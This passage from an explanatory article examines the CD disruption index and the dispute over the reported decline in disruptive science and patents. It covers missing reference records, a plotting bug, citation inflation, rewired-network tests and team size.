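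These data already showed a decline, with the average patent from the early 2000s less disruptive than the average patent from the late 1970s. But the correlation between a patent's score and the year it was granted was only −0.09, so a straight-line trend would account for less than 1 percent of the variation in scores.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, were the first to apply the index to scientific papers, using about 42 million. One of their examples of disruptive work is the 1987 paper that introduced the sandpile model. Most later authors who cited that paper did not cite its references. Their main finding was that work by larger teams is less disruptive. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute that result largely to the longer reference lists of larger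 teams.

### The reported decline

Park and colleagues applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from six databases. Their main results come from 25 million Web of Science papers published between 1945 and 2010, and from US patents granted between 1976 and 2010. The average CD5 fell in all four broad areas of science and all five categories of patents. These are the smallest and largest falls for each:

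| Field | Average CD5 at the start | Average CD5 in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the social sciences | 0.52 (1945) | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers in the physical sciences | 0.36 (1945) | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents in computers and communications | 0.30 (1980) | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents in drugs and medicine | 0.38 (1980) | 0.03 | 91.5% |

A fall of 100 percent means that the average disruption index reached zero, not that disruptive papers disappeared. If most papers had become strongly consolidating, like Kohn and Sham's, the average would have fallen below zero. On Lin and colleagues' reading of the index, the typical paper moved toward the middle of the scale, where major advances, whether disruptive or consolidating, are rare.

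Much of the decline also happened long ago. A referee noted in the study's published *Peer Review File* that the average for the physical sciences had been stable since 1980. The average for the life sciences had been nearly stable, apart from a sudden step around 1997 that might reflect a change in the database's coverage, and the average for patents had been level since about 2000. Scientists published far more papers in 2010 than in 1980, so the flat trend in the physical sciences is hard to explain if growth steadily makes papers less disruptive. The social sciences fit that idea better, because their average kept falling.

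Another referee noticed that papers with the maximum score of 1 were especially common before 1960 and asked whether the structure of the citation data had changed. Any cited paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, and critics later made this their main objection to the study.

Park and colleagues doubt that the decline came from scientists using up the easy discoveries, because different fields would probably not run out of them at similar rates. This argument is reasonable, but a general change in citation habits or record-keeping would also produce a similar decline in unrelated fields.

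### A lower average with as many disruptive papers

The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed over the period. Park and colleagues divided the papers that scored above zero, about five million of the 25 million, into four ranges. The yearly number in each of the three ranges above 0.25 stayed roughly constant while total output grew enormously. The same was true of patents.

The average disruption score can fall steeply even if the number of highly disruptive papers stays constant. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in a year, of which 100 score 0.6 and the rest score zero. The average is 0.06. Decades later, the field publishes 10,000 papers in a year, of which 100 again score 0.6 and the rest score zero. The average has fallen by 90 percent, to 0.006.

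The example still counts against the idea that more papers mean more chances of a breakthrough. If each paper had kept its original chance of scoring 0.6, the larger field would have had 1,000 such papers. Perhaps the additional papers were less original, or perhaps only so many papers can displace earlier work at once, because scientists can follow only so many changes of direction. Park and colleagues suggest there may be such a "carrying capacity." They also found that the mix of fields producing the most disruptive work changed considerably, which suggests that funding and how ripe a subject is for discovery also matter.

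Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they analyzed 41 million OpenAlex papers in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* The share of papers scoring above zero on the disruption index fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers remained stable.

### Evidence from words

Park and colleagues also checked whether the words in titles had become less varied, reasoning that disruptive work tends to introduce new words. They divided the number of different words in each year's titles by the total number of words. Between 1945 and 2010, this ratio fell for papers by between 76.5 percent (social sciences) and 88 percent (technology). For patents, it fell by between 32.5 and 81 percent from 1980 to 2010. New pairings of words also became rarer.

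This evidence does not depend on citations, but the ratio tends to fall whenever there is more text, because most of the words in an additional title have appeared before. If the number of different words grew with the square root of the total, for example, 16 times as much text would contain only four times as many different words. The ratio would fall by 75 percent even if scientists were as inventive as ever. A fairer comparison would use the same number of words from each year. Most of the fall in the ratio for papers also came before 1970.

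The evidence from verbs is weaker. Park and colleagues report that verbs of creation and discovery, such as "produce," "form" and "determine," gave way to verbs of improvement and application, such as "enhance" and "use." Two referees doubted that "produce" indicates disruption, because it can also mean making more of something familiar. In patent titles, "produce" fell from 2.00 to 1.54 of every 100 verbs between the first and last decades, but "form" rose from 1.00 to 2.43.

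### Narrower use of earlier work

Park and colleagues suggest that the decline occurred because scientists and inventors are relying on a narrower range of earlier work. They found that cited work had become less diverse, and that the most-cited 1 percent of papers and patents received a growing share of citations. Authors also cited themselves more, and their references were older on average.

The researchers also found that papers were more disruptive in fields and years where authors cited a wider range of work, and less disruptive when authors cited more of their own work. The direction of causation is unclear. Scientists who set out to extend their earlier results will naturally cite them, so self-citation may be a sign of consolidating work rather than a cause of it.

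The study's findings on older references are contradictory. Its main text associates citing older work with less disruption, but its methods section reports that papers citing older work were more disruptive when other factors were held constant. If the methods section is right, the rising age of references cannot help explain the decline in disruption.

### Robustness checks

Park and colleagues tested their main result in several ways, and the decline appeared each time:

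- They repeated the analysis with papers from four other databases: JSTOR, PubMed, Microsoft Academic Graph and the American Physical Society's collection.
- They extended the citation window to ten years, and then to all citations up to 2017. The decline was somewhat steeper in both cases.
- They tried two variants of the index on random samples of 100,000 papers and 100,000 patents. One leaves out Nₖ, and the other counts only Nᵢ in the numerator.
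- They looked separately at Nobel-winning papers and at papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, to see whether falling quality explained the trend.
- They adjusted for longer reference lists by subtracting a paper's number of references from Nₖ, which is a small correction when Nₖ is in the hundreds or thousands.
- They used regressions to control for the number of new papers, the length of reference lists and the size of teams.
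- They compared the real scores with scores from citation networks that they had randomly rewired.

Growth in Nₖ pushes every score toward zero, but it cannot be the whole explanation for the decline, because the decline persists in the variant without Nₖ. The checks also make it unlikely that the decline comes from a single database or one choice of window. They are less able to rule out errors common to many databases, such as missing reference lists in older records.

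A 2026 inventory by Wu and colleagues, including Park, Leahey and Funk, lists 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, and the large majority report a decline. But many of the studies apply some version of the same index to overlapping records, so they are not all independent confirmations of the decline.

### Disruption and field size

Park and colleagues mainly compared scores over time. Chu and Evans's last two predictions are about field size instead. They expected a smaller share of papers to be disruptive in years when a field publishes more, and each new paper to have a smaller chance of being highly disruptive. To test this, Chu and Evans used the scores from the 2017 study of team size rather than CD5. The last column of this table multiplies their estimated share of highly disruptive papers by the size of the field:

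| Papers published per year | Share scoring above zero | Share highly disruptive | Implied number highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Both predictions hold in these data. But the larger fields still have more highly disruptive papers in total, about seven times as many for 100 times the output. The first 9,000 additional papers add 272 highly disruptive ones, and the next 90,000 add only 240.

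Chu and Evans also use "highly disruptive" generously, for any paper in the top 5 percent of scores, which begins at 0.0256. The paper in the earlier example, with a score of 0.2, would easily qualify, but it would miss the 0.25 cutoff that Park and colleagues use to count the most disruptive work.

The two columns of shares could have different causes. A larger Nₖ brings a score closer to zero but cannot make a positive score negative. High scores could be rarer in large fields because more papers there cite a work's references but not the work itself. That could not explain the fall from 49 to 13 percent in the share above zero, which requires Nⱼ to exceed Nᵢ for more papers.

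Chu and Evans's theory provides a reason for that, since it predicts that authors in crowded fields will cite famous papers as badges. Suppose a new paper cites a famous one, and later authors who use only the new paper cite both out of habit. Each of their papers adds to Nⱼ, so the new paper appears consolidating. If the theory is right, scores should fall in large fields partly because of how authors cite, which makes the decline weaker evidence that new ideas displace old ones less often.

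These figures also do not fully separate field size from time, because they combine fields from many different years and most very large fields are recent. Comparing large and small fields within the same year would be a more direct test.

Other evidence on growth is mixed. In Park and colleagues' regressions, a larger accumulated stock of papers in a field was associated with more disruptive papers, while a larger stock of patents was associated with less disruptive patents. The result for papers fits poorly with the burden-of-knowledge theory. It is less of a problem for Chu and Evans's theory, which concerns the number of papers published each year, though a field's stock and yearly output usually grow together.

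AI research is also hard to explain if disruptiveness depends mainly on yearly output and falls as output grows. One study in the 2026 inventory found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, when the field was expanding rapidly, although another found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades.

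## Missing references in the databases

Part of the reported decline in disruptiveness comes from how the index treats works without references. If a database lists no references for a work, no later paper can count as citing them, so Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, and the formula becomes

CD = (Nᵢ − 0) / (Nᵢ + 0 + 0) = 1.

A single citation is enough for this perfect score. With no citations, the score is undefined (0/0). An obscure conference paper with one citation and no recorded references therefore ranks above Watson and Crick's paper on DNA. The formula gives the same result whether a paper cited nothing or the database is missing its reference list.

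These zero-reference records can produce a decline by themselves. Suppose they make up 20 percent of the cited papers from an early year, and the other papers average 0.02. The overall average is then about 0.22. If better record-keeping later reduces their share to 2 percent, the average drops to about 0.04, a fall of more than 80 percent, even though the other papers' scores haven't changed.

### The papers that the charts left out

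Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that a similar problem explains the decline that Park and colleagues reported in 2023. A bug in the plotting software silently dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents that scored exactly 1, the highest value, from the 2023 study's histograms. The yearly averages still included them.

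Works scoring 1 were only 4.3 percent of the papers and 4.9 percent of the patents, but they have a large effect on the average because most other scores are close to zero. Park and colleagues later reported an average score of 0.040 for papers. If that figure covers the same papers, those scoring 1 contribute 0.043 to it, and the others must average slightly below zero.

The public Web of Science data did not show how many references each paper had, so Holst and colleagues analyzed 39.9 million papers in SciSciNet, an open database. Of the papers that scored 1, 97 percent had no recorded references. The figure for patents was 78 percent. In both cases, the share of records with no references fell over time, following a curve much like the reported decline.

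When Holst and colleagues removed every paper that scored 1 from the Web of Science data, the decline almost disappeared. The same happened in four other databases that the 2023 study had used as checks. In the patent data, a much smaller decline remained. This test is crude because removing the highest scores would also hide a real decline in highly disruptive work. But in SciSciNet and the patent data, they could remove the zero-reference records alone, and the results were similar.

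Holst and colleagues also compared random samples of zero-reference records with the original documents, and found references in 93 of 100 papers and 98 of 100 patents. The other seven papers were four entries from lists of abstracts, a conference paper, a news article and a technical report, none of which seems likely to be a scientific breakthrough. However, the team had to draw 238 papers to find 100 that they could read, and the other 138 may have been different.

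The robustness checks in the 2023 study could not have caught the problem, because a cited record with no references scores 1 in any database and with either variant of the index. The regressions controlled for the number of references linearly, as if each additional reference changed the score by the same amount, but the score jumps at zero references.

### How much of the decline remains

Holst and colleagues added a separate term to the regression for zero-reference records. This gives those records their own average, so a change in how common they are no longer looks like a change in disruptiveness. With the term added, the regression explained 95 percent of the variation in scores for SciSciNet papers, up from 15 percent. Knowing whether the database lists any references for a paper is therefore almost enough to predict its score.

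Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, applied the critics' control to their own data. The table shows how far predicted disruptiveness fell in each analysis:

| Data | Analysis | Fall without the control | Fall with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciSciNet papers, 1944–2011 | Holst and colleagues | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Web of Science papers, 1945–2010 | Park and colleagues | not given | 0.082 |
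| Patents, 1980–2010 | Holst and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Patents, 1980–2010 | Park and colleagues | not given | 0.155 |

The two teams analyzed the same 2.9 million patent records and both found that more than half of the fall disappears and about 40 percent remains, but they disagree about how to describe this result. For papers, the remaining fall is twice as large in Web of Science as in SciSciNet, but it is still small compared with the original falls in average scores, which were 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences. However, the regression also adjusts for other factors, such as team size.

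Park and colleagues criticize Holst and colleagues for judging the result from a graph and not mentioning that their own regression showed a statistically significant decline. The complaint about the omission is fair, but with tens of millions of papers, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more.

To show that the fall of 0.082 is large, Park and colleagues compare it with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They add that an increase of that size would lift a median paper to the 93rd percentile. The fall for patents is about as large as the gap between the average patent (0.123) and 37 landmark patents (0.270).

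These comparisons are less impressive than they sound, because most papers score so close to zero that a small change in score moves a paper past most of the others. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, make the same objection to percentile rankings of disruption scores. Nobel-winning papers also tend to be older than the average paper, so part of their advantage may come from the trend the comparison is meant to put in perspective.

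The decline also appears when Park and colleagues leave out zero-reference papers, which is a better argument that it is real. Without them, the average paper's percentile on the disruption index fell by 15.5 points in SciSciNet between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues also found declines on four other measures in both SciSciNet and Web of Science. One of these measures ignores Nₖ, and another records only whether a paper scores above zero. Missing reference lists therefore cannot explain the whole decline, though longer reference lists might explain some of the rest.

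### Editorials, children's books and real pioneers

Park and colleagues also argue that SciSciNet is a poor database for this purpose. The share of records with no references is about three times as large in SciSciNet as in their own data. When they matched SciSciNet's papers to Web of Science, about 20 percent of the matched items were not research articles or reviews of research. These included 2.8 million editorials, letters, corrections and similar items, 1.5 million books and conference proceedings, and 254,000 reviews of books and performances. Searches of the titles turned up 456 *For Dummies* guides, 26 books by Dr. Seuss and several about Captain Underpants.

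Such items fell from 40 percent of the sample in 1945 to 8 percent in 2010. Park and colleagues say that this change alone could explain why zero-reference records became rarer in SciSciNet, even if record-keeping did not improve. If so, SciSciNet would be a bad guide to the 2023 study, which used only research articles. The decline in disruptiveness in SciSciNet would still not be real, since an editorial with a score of 1 is no more disruptive than a paper whose references are missing.

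Holst and colleagues found references in the original documents for 93 of the 100 zero-reference records they checked. This seems to contradict the explanation that such records were mostly editorials and children's books, few of which should have references. The two findings may be compatible, because the check covered only papers they could find and read. A picture book is unlikely to be available as a PDF, so many of the non-research items may have been among the 138 they had to skip.

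Park and colleagues found 48 of the 100 sampled papers in Web of Science, which had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. The 2023 study had excluded the other three because two were not in English and one was a review. In a comparison of 23.6 million papers, 19.1 percent had references in Web of Science but not in SciSciNet, while only 1.2 percent had references in SciSciNet but not in Web of Science.

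This is good evidence that Web of Science has better records, but it does not show that those records are good enough for the disruption index. The larger comparison counted references to works not in Web of Science. The index depends on links between papers in the database, so it cannot use those references. A 1950 paper that cites only books and journals outside the database could have a complete reference list in Web of Science and still score 1. Coverage of older literature is often patchy, so this could happen more often with early papers.

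Park and colleagues also say that they deliberately included works with no references, because some pioneering works have nothing to cite. Their examples include the patent on monoclonal antibodies and the one at issue in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the US Supreme Court case about patenting a living organism. Neither cited an earlier patent. They also name Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper on holography. In a 1985 paper on the mathematics of cutting paper, Overmars and Welzl explained their empty reference list by writing that "no references on this topic seem to exist."

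Leaving out such works would be a mistake in a search for individual breakthroughs, but it probably does little harm when measuring a trend, because real pioneers seem to be rare among zero-reference records. None of the seven papers without references in the critics' sample was an obvious pioneer. The index also cannot distinguish pioneers from editorials or faulty records, since all three score 1. Researchers could check the most highly cited zero-reference works by hand and leave out the rest.

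### Patents that cite older patents

For patents, the missing references have a simpler cause. The electronic records that the 2023 study used begin in 1976, and it did not count references to patents granted before then. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) illustrates the effect with a 1980 patent that cites 13 patents from 1958 to 1974. That patent has no references in the 2023 study's data, while a 2003 patent that cites 11 patents from 1987 to 2001 keeps all of them.

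In the data with older references missing, 38 percent of patents from 1980 appear to cite no earlier patent, but restoring those references reduces the share to less than 2 percent. It also lowers the average score in 1980 from 0.39 to 0.09, while scores in later years change much less. Macher and colleagues calculate that the missing references account for 88 percent of the fall in the average score between 1980 and 2010. The effect was largest for mechanical inventions and smallest for information technology, where patents tend to cite more recent work.

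The researchers' most convincing test was to move the cutoff. When they ignored references to patents from before 1986, and then from before 1996, the average score was high just after each new cutoff and fell steeply over the next few years. Because the steep fall moved with the cutoff, the cutoff must have caused it, rather than a collapse in innovation.

Another gap in the data has the opposite effect. Under a 1999 law, the US patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing, and later patents often cite these applications. The 2023 study left out such references, which raised the scores of recent patents and made the decline look smaller. After filling both gaps, Macher and colleagues found that the average score was fairly stable from 2005 and fell only slightly between 1980 and 2016. The number of patents scoring above 0.75 more than doubled over the same period, though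 the total number of patents also grew.

Park and colleagues reviewed the 100 patents in the critics' sample and found only one missing reference that met the rules of their study. Those rules cover ordinary US patents and exclude foreign patents, applications and scientific papers. Park and colleagues defend the exclusions as standard practice, because the records for those documents are inconsistent. This defense does not answer the objection about older US patents, which 49 of the 100 sampled patents cited. A standard rule can still distort a trend if it removes more references from early patents than from late ones.

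A control for zero-reference records does not solve the problem either, because many early patents lost only some of their references. Suppose a patent cites ten earlier ones, eight of them from before 1976. Ten later patents cite it, and six of those also cite one of the eight. Another ten cite its references but not the patent itself, and five of these cite only pre-1976 ones. The true score is (4 − 6)/20, or −0.1. If the eight older references are missing, the score becomes 10/15, or about 0.67. The control does not correct for this because the patent still has two references.

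Partial losses like this probably explain much of the fall of about 0.155 that both teams found for patents. With complete references to earlier US patents, the average in 1980 was only 0.09, so a fall of 0.155 would have taken it below zero. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the regression includes other controls, but Macher and colleagues' correction deals with the missing references more directly.

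### Randomly rewired citation networks

The two teams also disagree about a simulation in the 2023 study. Suppose paper A cites B, and paper C cites D. The simulation swaps the citations, so that A cites D and C cites B, but only if A and C share a publication year, as do B and D. After about 100 swaps per citation, the links are random, but each paper still has its original year, number of references and number of citations.

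Park and colleagues made ten rewired networks in this way and compared each paper's real score with its scores in those networks:

z = (real score − average rewired score) / standard deviation of the rewired scores.

The average z-score was negative and fell over time. They concluded that papers were becoming less disruptive than chance would predict, and that changes in the network's structure could not explain the decline.

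Holst and colleagues plotted the average disruption scores themselves and found that they fell in the rewired networks almost exactly as they did in the real ones. After rewiring, a zero-reference record still has no references and still has its citations, so it scores 1 however many swaps the program makes. They took this as proof that zero-reference records drive the decline. They also found that the gap between real and rewired scores was narrowing and attributed the falling z-scores to a shrinking standard deviation.

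Park and colleagues reply that the rewired averages would fall even without zero-reference records. Rewiring almost eliminates Nⱼ, because a randomly chosen paper is very unlikely to cite both a work and one of its references. Suppose the work and the reference each receive nine citations from a year's 100,000 papers, and each of those papers cites ten works. The expected number of papers citing both is only about 0.0007. A rewired score is therefore approximately

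CD ≈ C / (C + Nₖ),

where C is the number of citations that the work receives. Nₖ stays about the same after rewiring. If it grows over the years relative to C, scores will fall in the rewired networks too.

This is a sound objection to treating the simulation as proof, because rewiring preserves more than the zero-reference records. But the objection also weakens the original finding. If a growing Nₖ lowers scores in networks with random links, it probably lowers the real averages too, and those averages were the main evidence for the decline.

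Park and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the variant of the index without Nₖ. The real scores fell over time, while the rewired ones stayed flat. The flat line adds little evidence, however, because when Nⱼ is close to zero the variant reduces to Nᵢ/Nᵢ, and nearly every rewired paper scores about 1 in every year, whatever the quality of the data.

Petersen and colleagues object to the whole rewiring procedure. It leaves the numbers of references and citations unchanged, so it cannot remove errors in those numbers or the effects of citation inflation. They also consider the z-scores an artifact. Rewired scores are always positive, so any paper with a negative real score must have a negative z-score. The rewired scores of a given paper also barely vary, so dividing by their standard deviation makes small differences look very large.

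In their final use of the simulation, Park and colleagues avoided the division. They added each paper's rewired score to the regression, along with the critics' control for zero-reference records. With both included, disruptiveness fell by 0.044 for papers and 0.068 for patents, roughly half as much as with the critics' control alone. This is their most cautious estimate of the decline, but the patent figure still relies on the data without pre-1976 references.

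### The exchange in *Nature*

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on August 12, 2026, almost three years after Holst and colleagues submitted the critique. The preprint's title had called dataset artifacts "the Hidden Drivers" of the decline, but the published title makes the weaker claim that they "can partially drive" it.

The two universities' statements were less restrained. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, quoted the project's leader, Vincent Ginis, as saying that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction. Ginis added that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the team had refuted the criticism. It quoted Park as saying that a large decline remains, and Funk as saying that the interesting question is now why disruptiveness is declining.

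The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Park and colleagues accept that the plotting bug affected two of their charts, but point out that their calculations used all the data. Both teams' regressions show a smaller but measurable decline when they control for zero-reference records, and the word "partially" in the critics' new title is consistent with one. They still disagree about whether that decline is large enough to matter, whether zero-reference works belong in the analysis at all, and whose data are more reliable.

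The argument about data is hard for outsiders to judge. Holst told The Economist (*Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, 2026) that the critics had reconstructed how the 2023 study used Web of Science, and that their critique held there too. Funk replied that they had done the reconstruction improperly. The Web of Science license had prevented Park and colleagues from publishing the records that would settle the point. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) blame this secrecy for much of the quarrel and argue that researchers who study science should use open databases. Holst and colleagues have since posted a further reply online. According to Curry's *Meta Morsels 3* (2026), the dispute was still not fully resolved by late October, but there were hints of a compromise.

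A neutral team with a Web of Science license could repeat the critics' check of original documents, using papers from that database instead of SciSciNet. The team could draw a few hundred papers per decade from the 972,161 that scored 1 and count how many cited earlier research that the index had missed. If that proportion were low even for the 1940s and 1950s, the original decline would be much more credible.

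## Longer reference lists and citation inflation

Even with perfect records, the disruption index would tend to fall as reference lists get longer. Citation inflation is the growth in the total number of citations as scientists publish more papers and cite more in each one. Petersen and colleagues estimate that the total in the Web of Science grows by about 5.1 percent a year, which doubles it in 13.6 years. More papers account for 3.3 percentage points of that growth and longer lists for the other 1.8. *Nature* has published roughly the same number of papers each year since the 1960s, so growth in the number of citations its papers make comes mainly from longer lists. Its average paper had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020.

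### How longer lists lower the score

Dividing the top and bottom of the index by Nᵢ + Nⱼ, the number of later papers that cite the work, gives

CD = [(Nᵢ − Nⱼ)/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ)] / [1 + Nₖ/(Nᵢ + Nⱼ)].

The numerator depends only on the share of papers citing the work that also cite its references. The denominator grows with the number of papers that cite the references but not the work. In the earlier example, with six papers in Nᵢ, two in Nⱼ and 12 in Nₖ, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 2.5, so the score is 0.2.

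Now suppose the same paper had listed a few more references. Other scientists cite those references too, which adds 20 papers to Nₖ. One of the six papers counted as citing only the new work also cites an added reference, so it moves from Nᵢ to Nⱼ.

| | Nᵢ | Nⱼ | Nₖ | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 20 more papers cite only the references | 6 | 2 | 32 | 0.1 |
| One citing paper also moves to Nⱼ | 5 | 3 | 32 | 0.05 |

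The score has fallen by three quarters, although the paper's ideas are the same.

If a paper and each of its r references receive about the same number of citations, with little overlap among the citing papers, Nₖ is about r(Nᵢ + Nⱼ). The denominator is then about 1 + r, or 8 for a paper with 7 references and 52 for one with 51. With the same numerator, the second paper's score would be less than a sixth of the first's.

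This calculation does not include the number of papers in the field. If a field doubles its output, the work and its references gain or lose citations together. Growth would lower the score in this way only if reference lists also got longer, or if citations shifted toward famous papers that many authors cite.

The numerator can change even more, because it can become negative. Suppose each reference has an independent 2 percent chance of appearing in a later paper that cites the work. For a work with r references, the chance that none of them appears is 0.98^r, which is 87 percent for 7 references and 36 percent for 51. The numerator therefore falls from 0.74 to −0.29. The 2 percent figure should also rise over time, because the citing papers' reference lists are growing too.

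Chu and Evans found that a smaller share of papers score above zero in larger fields. Some of this difference may come from longer reference lists rather than field size, because most of the largest fields are recent and recent papers have longer lists.

The two effects can also work against each other, because a larger Nₖ raises a negative score toward zero. This may be why the studies Leibel and Bornmann reviewed did not find a steady decline. In five Web of Science fields, scores decreased with the number of references among papers with fewer than ten, but increased among papers with more than ten.

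A single highly cited reference can also account for most of the drop in a paper's disruption score. Petersen and colleagues drew two small networks that differed only in how many papers cited one of the references. The score was 0.69 with a citation count typical of the 1980s and 0.45 with one typical of the 2000s. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) goes further and argues that the burden on a paper's score comes from its most-cited reference, not from the number of references. With that burden and a measure of local displacement held constant, the length of the reference list no longer mattered to the score.

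This rebuttal is weaker than it seems, because longer lists are more likely to include a famous paper. If 1 percent of references go to very famous papers, a list of 7 has a 7 percent chance of including one and a list of 51 has a 40 percent chance. Holding the most-cited reference constant therefore removes one of the main ways length affects the score.

### How much of the decline this could explain

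Petersen and colleagues simulated the growth of a scientific literature to see whether inflation alone could lower the average index. Each simulation began with 30 papers that had five references each. The number of papers and the length of their reference lists then grew at the rates measured in the Web of Science. In one set of ten simulations, this continued for 150 periods, until new papers had 73 references. In another set, lists stopped growing in period 108, at 34 references. Up to that period, the average index fell in both sets by about as much as Park and colleagues had reported for real papers. It then kept falling toward zero in the simulations where lists kept growing, but began to rise in those where lists had stopped growing.

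The simulated papers did not differ in originality, so the index can fall without a decline in originality. But the model probably exaggerates the effect of longer reference lists. It produced a decline about as large as the reported one, even though every simulated paper had at least five references. Much of the real decline seems to come from records with no references, which would leave less for longer lists to explain.

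In a companion paper, *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), the same team simulated a cap on the length of reference lists in all journals. This made the distribution of disruption scores much more stable, though growth in the number of papers still caused some variation.

Petersen and colleagues looked for evidence in real papers from *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In 2011 the journal began offering authors a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus, and it reviewed submissions in both formats the same way. About one in eight of the 18,644 articles it published from 2011 to 2015 were PNAS Plus articles. These averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but had similar numbers of authors and citations. Petersen and colleagues compared the absolute values of the scores, which ignore the sign, to focus on how far longer lists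 pull scores toward zero. The PNAS Plus scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in list length accounted for the entire gap.

The effect was tiny, however. They estimate that doubling a reference list lowers the absolute score by about 0.0027, so the rise from 7 to 51 references in *Nature* would lower it by about 0.008. Controlling for zero-reference records, Park and colleagues estimate that the index fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, about ten times as much.

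The comparison may understate the full effect. Scores change fastest among papers with very short reference lists, which are probably rare in PNAS. And because the same later papers cited articles in both formats, the comparison cannot measure the effect of longer lists in the citing papers. Authors also chose the format themselves, so the articles may have differed in other ways.

Huang and Xie also found a small effect in 47.1 million OpenAlex papers, all with at least five references. The average disruption index fell by only 0.0165 between the shortest reference lists and its low point at about 30 references. In networks with randomly reassigned citations, it fell by 0.0141. They conclude that about 85 percent of the observed decline would occur even without any real differences in disruption. However, scores in the random networks stayed positive as they fell toward zero, while the real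 average turned negative at about 11 references.

Huang and Xie left out papers with one to four recorded references. If longer lists explain much of the decline since 1945, most of the effect probably comes from those papers. Short lists are hard to tell from incomplete ones in old records, so this part of the argument again depends on the quality of the data.

Petersen and colleagues also looked for a trend in the score over time, using 7.8 million SciSciNet papers published from 1995 to 2015. Their regression adjusted for the number of references, citations and authors, and allowed each to have a curved relationship with the score. The remaining change was only 0.00045, or 0.06 standard deviations, with a slight rise in the later years.

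Wu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the original 2023 study, make two objections in their 2026 inventory of studies. One is that the steepest decline came between 1945 and 1990, before this sample begins. They are right, which greatly limits what the regression can show. A flat trend after 1995 does not contradict a steep fall before then, and the original averages for the physical sciences had already been flat since about 1980.

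The other objection is that Petersen and colleagues may have removed disruptive work by excluding papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations. The minimum number of references is the more serious problem. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA cited six works, so it would have been excluded even if it had appeared in 1995. Huang and Xie calculate that a minimum of ten references would exclude about 25 percent of otherwise eligible papers, compared with 11 percent for a minimum of five. But a lower minimum lets in more editorials and incomplete records.

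Comparing papers with similar numbers of references avoids some of these problems. *Disruptive papers in science are losing impact* (2023) compared papers with one or two references, five to ten, and more than ten, and found that the average score fell over time in all three groups. This is evidence that longer lists don't fully explain the decline. But the last group has no upper limit, so lists could still lengthen within it, and the first probably contains many incomplete records. Grouping papers by their own references also does not account for the longer lists of the papers that cite them.

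Attempts to correct the disruption index for inflation have produced conflicting results. Yu and others, cited by Park and colleagues, analyzed 114 million papers and still found a decline in disruption after allowing for both inflation and zero-reference records. Bentley and others, cited by Petersen and colleagues, adjusted the index for the growing numbers of papers and citations and found that disruption rose from the early 1990s to 2013. Both results could be right if most of the decline came before 1990.

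### Whether to control for the length of reference lists

Adjusting for list length could remove part of a real decline. Leibel and Bornmann (2025) explain this problem for team size in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, and it applies equally to changes over time.

Suppose the average score falls by 0.08, but only by 0.05 among papers with the same number of references. Lists may have grown because online journals have no page limits and search tools make references easy to find. If so, list length is a confounder, an outside influence that distorts the comparison, and 0.05 is the better estimate of the real decline. But lists may also have grown because new work depends on more earlier work. List length would then be a mediator, one of the steps by which science became more consolidating, and 0.08 would be the better estimate. Statisticians call the error of controlling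 for a mediator overcontrol bias.

Scientists with radically new ideas may have few predecessors to cite, so a short reference list can be a sign of originality. Leibel and Bornmann give the example of the 2005 paper in which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a measure of a scientist's output and citations. The paper had only six references and started a new line of research. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that it is unclear whether researchers should control for the number of references.

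The regressions cannot resolve this, because they show only that list length and disruption change together. A change in list length unrelated to the research would be more useful evidence. If a journal abolished a strict limit on references, researchers could compare similar papers from just before and just after the change. Any sudden drop in the index would have to come from how it is calculated, since the journal's authors would not have become less original so quickly. PNAS Plus came close to this, but its authors could choose the longer format when their work called for it.

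Whether to remove any decline that comes from greater dependence on earlier work also depends on what the index is for. That decline belongs in the result if the question is whether today's papers displace earlier work less often. There is more reason to remove it when studying whether scientists have become less inventive, because inventive scientists may simply have more earlier work to build on.

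### The dispute over team size

Correcting for the same problem has reversed a prominent finding about research teams. Wu, Wang and Evans reported in 2017, and again in *Nature* in 2019, that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. As teams grew from one member to 50, the disruption of their work dropped by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most-cited 5 percent of papers, but 72 percent more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5 percent. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and adjusted for their content.

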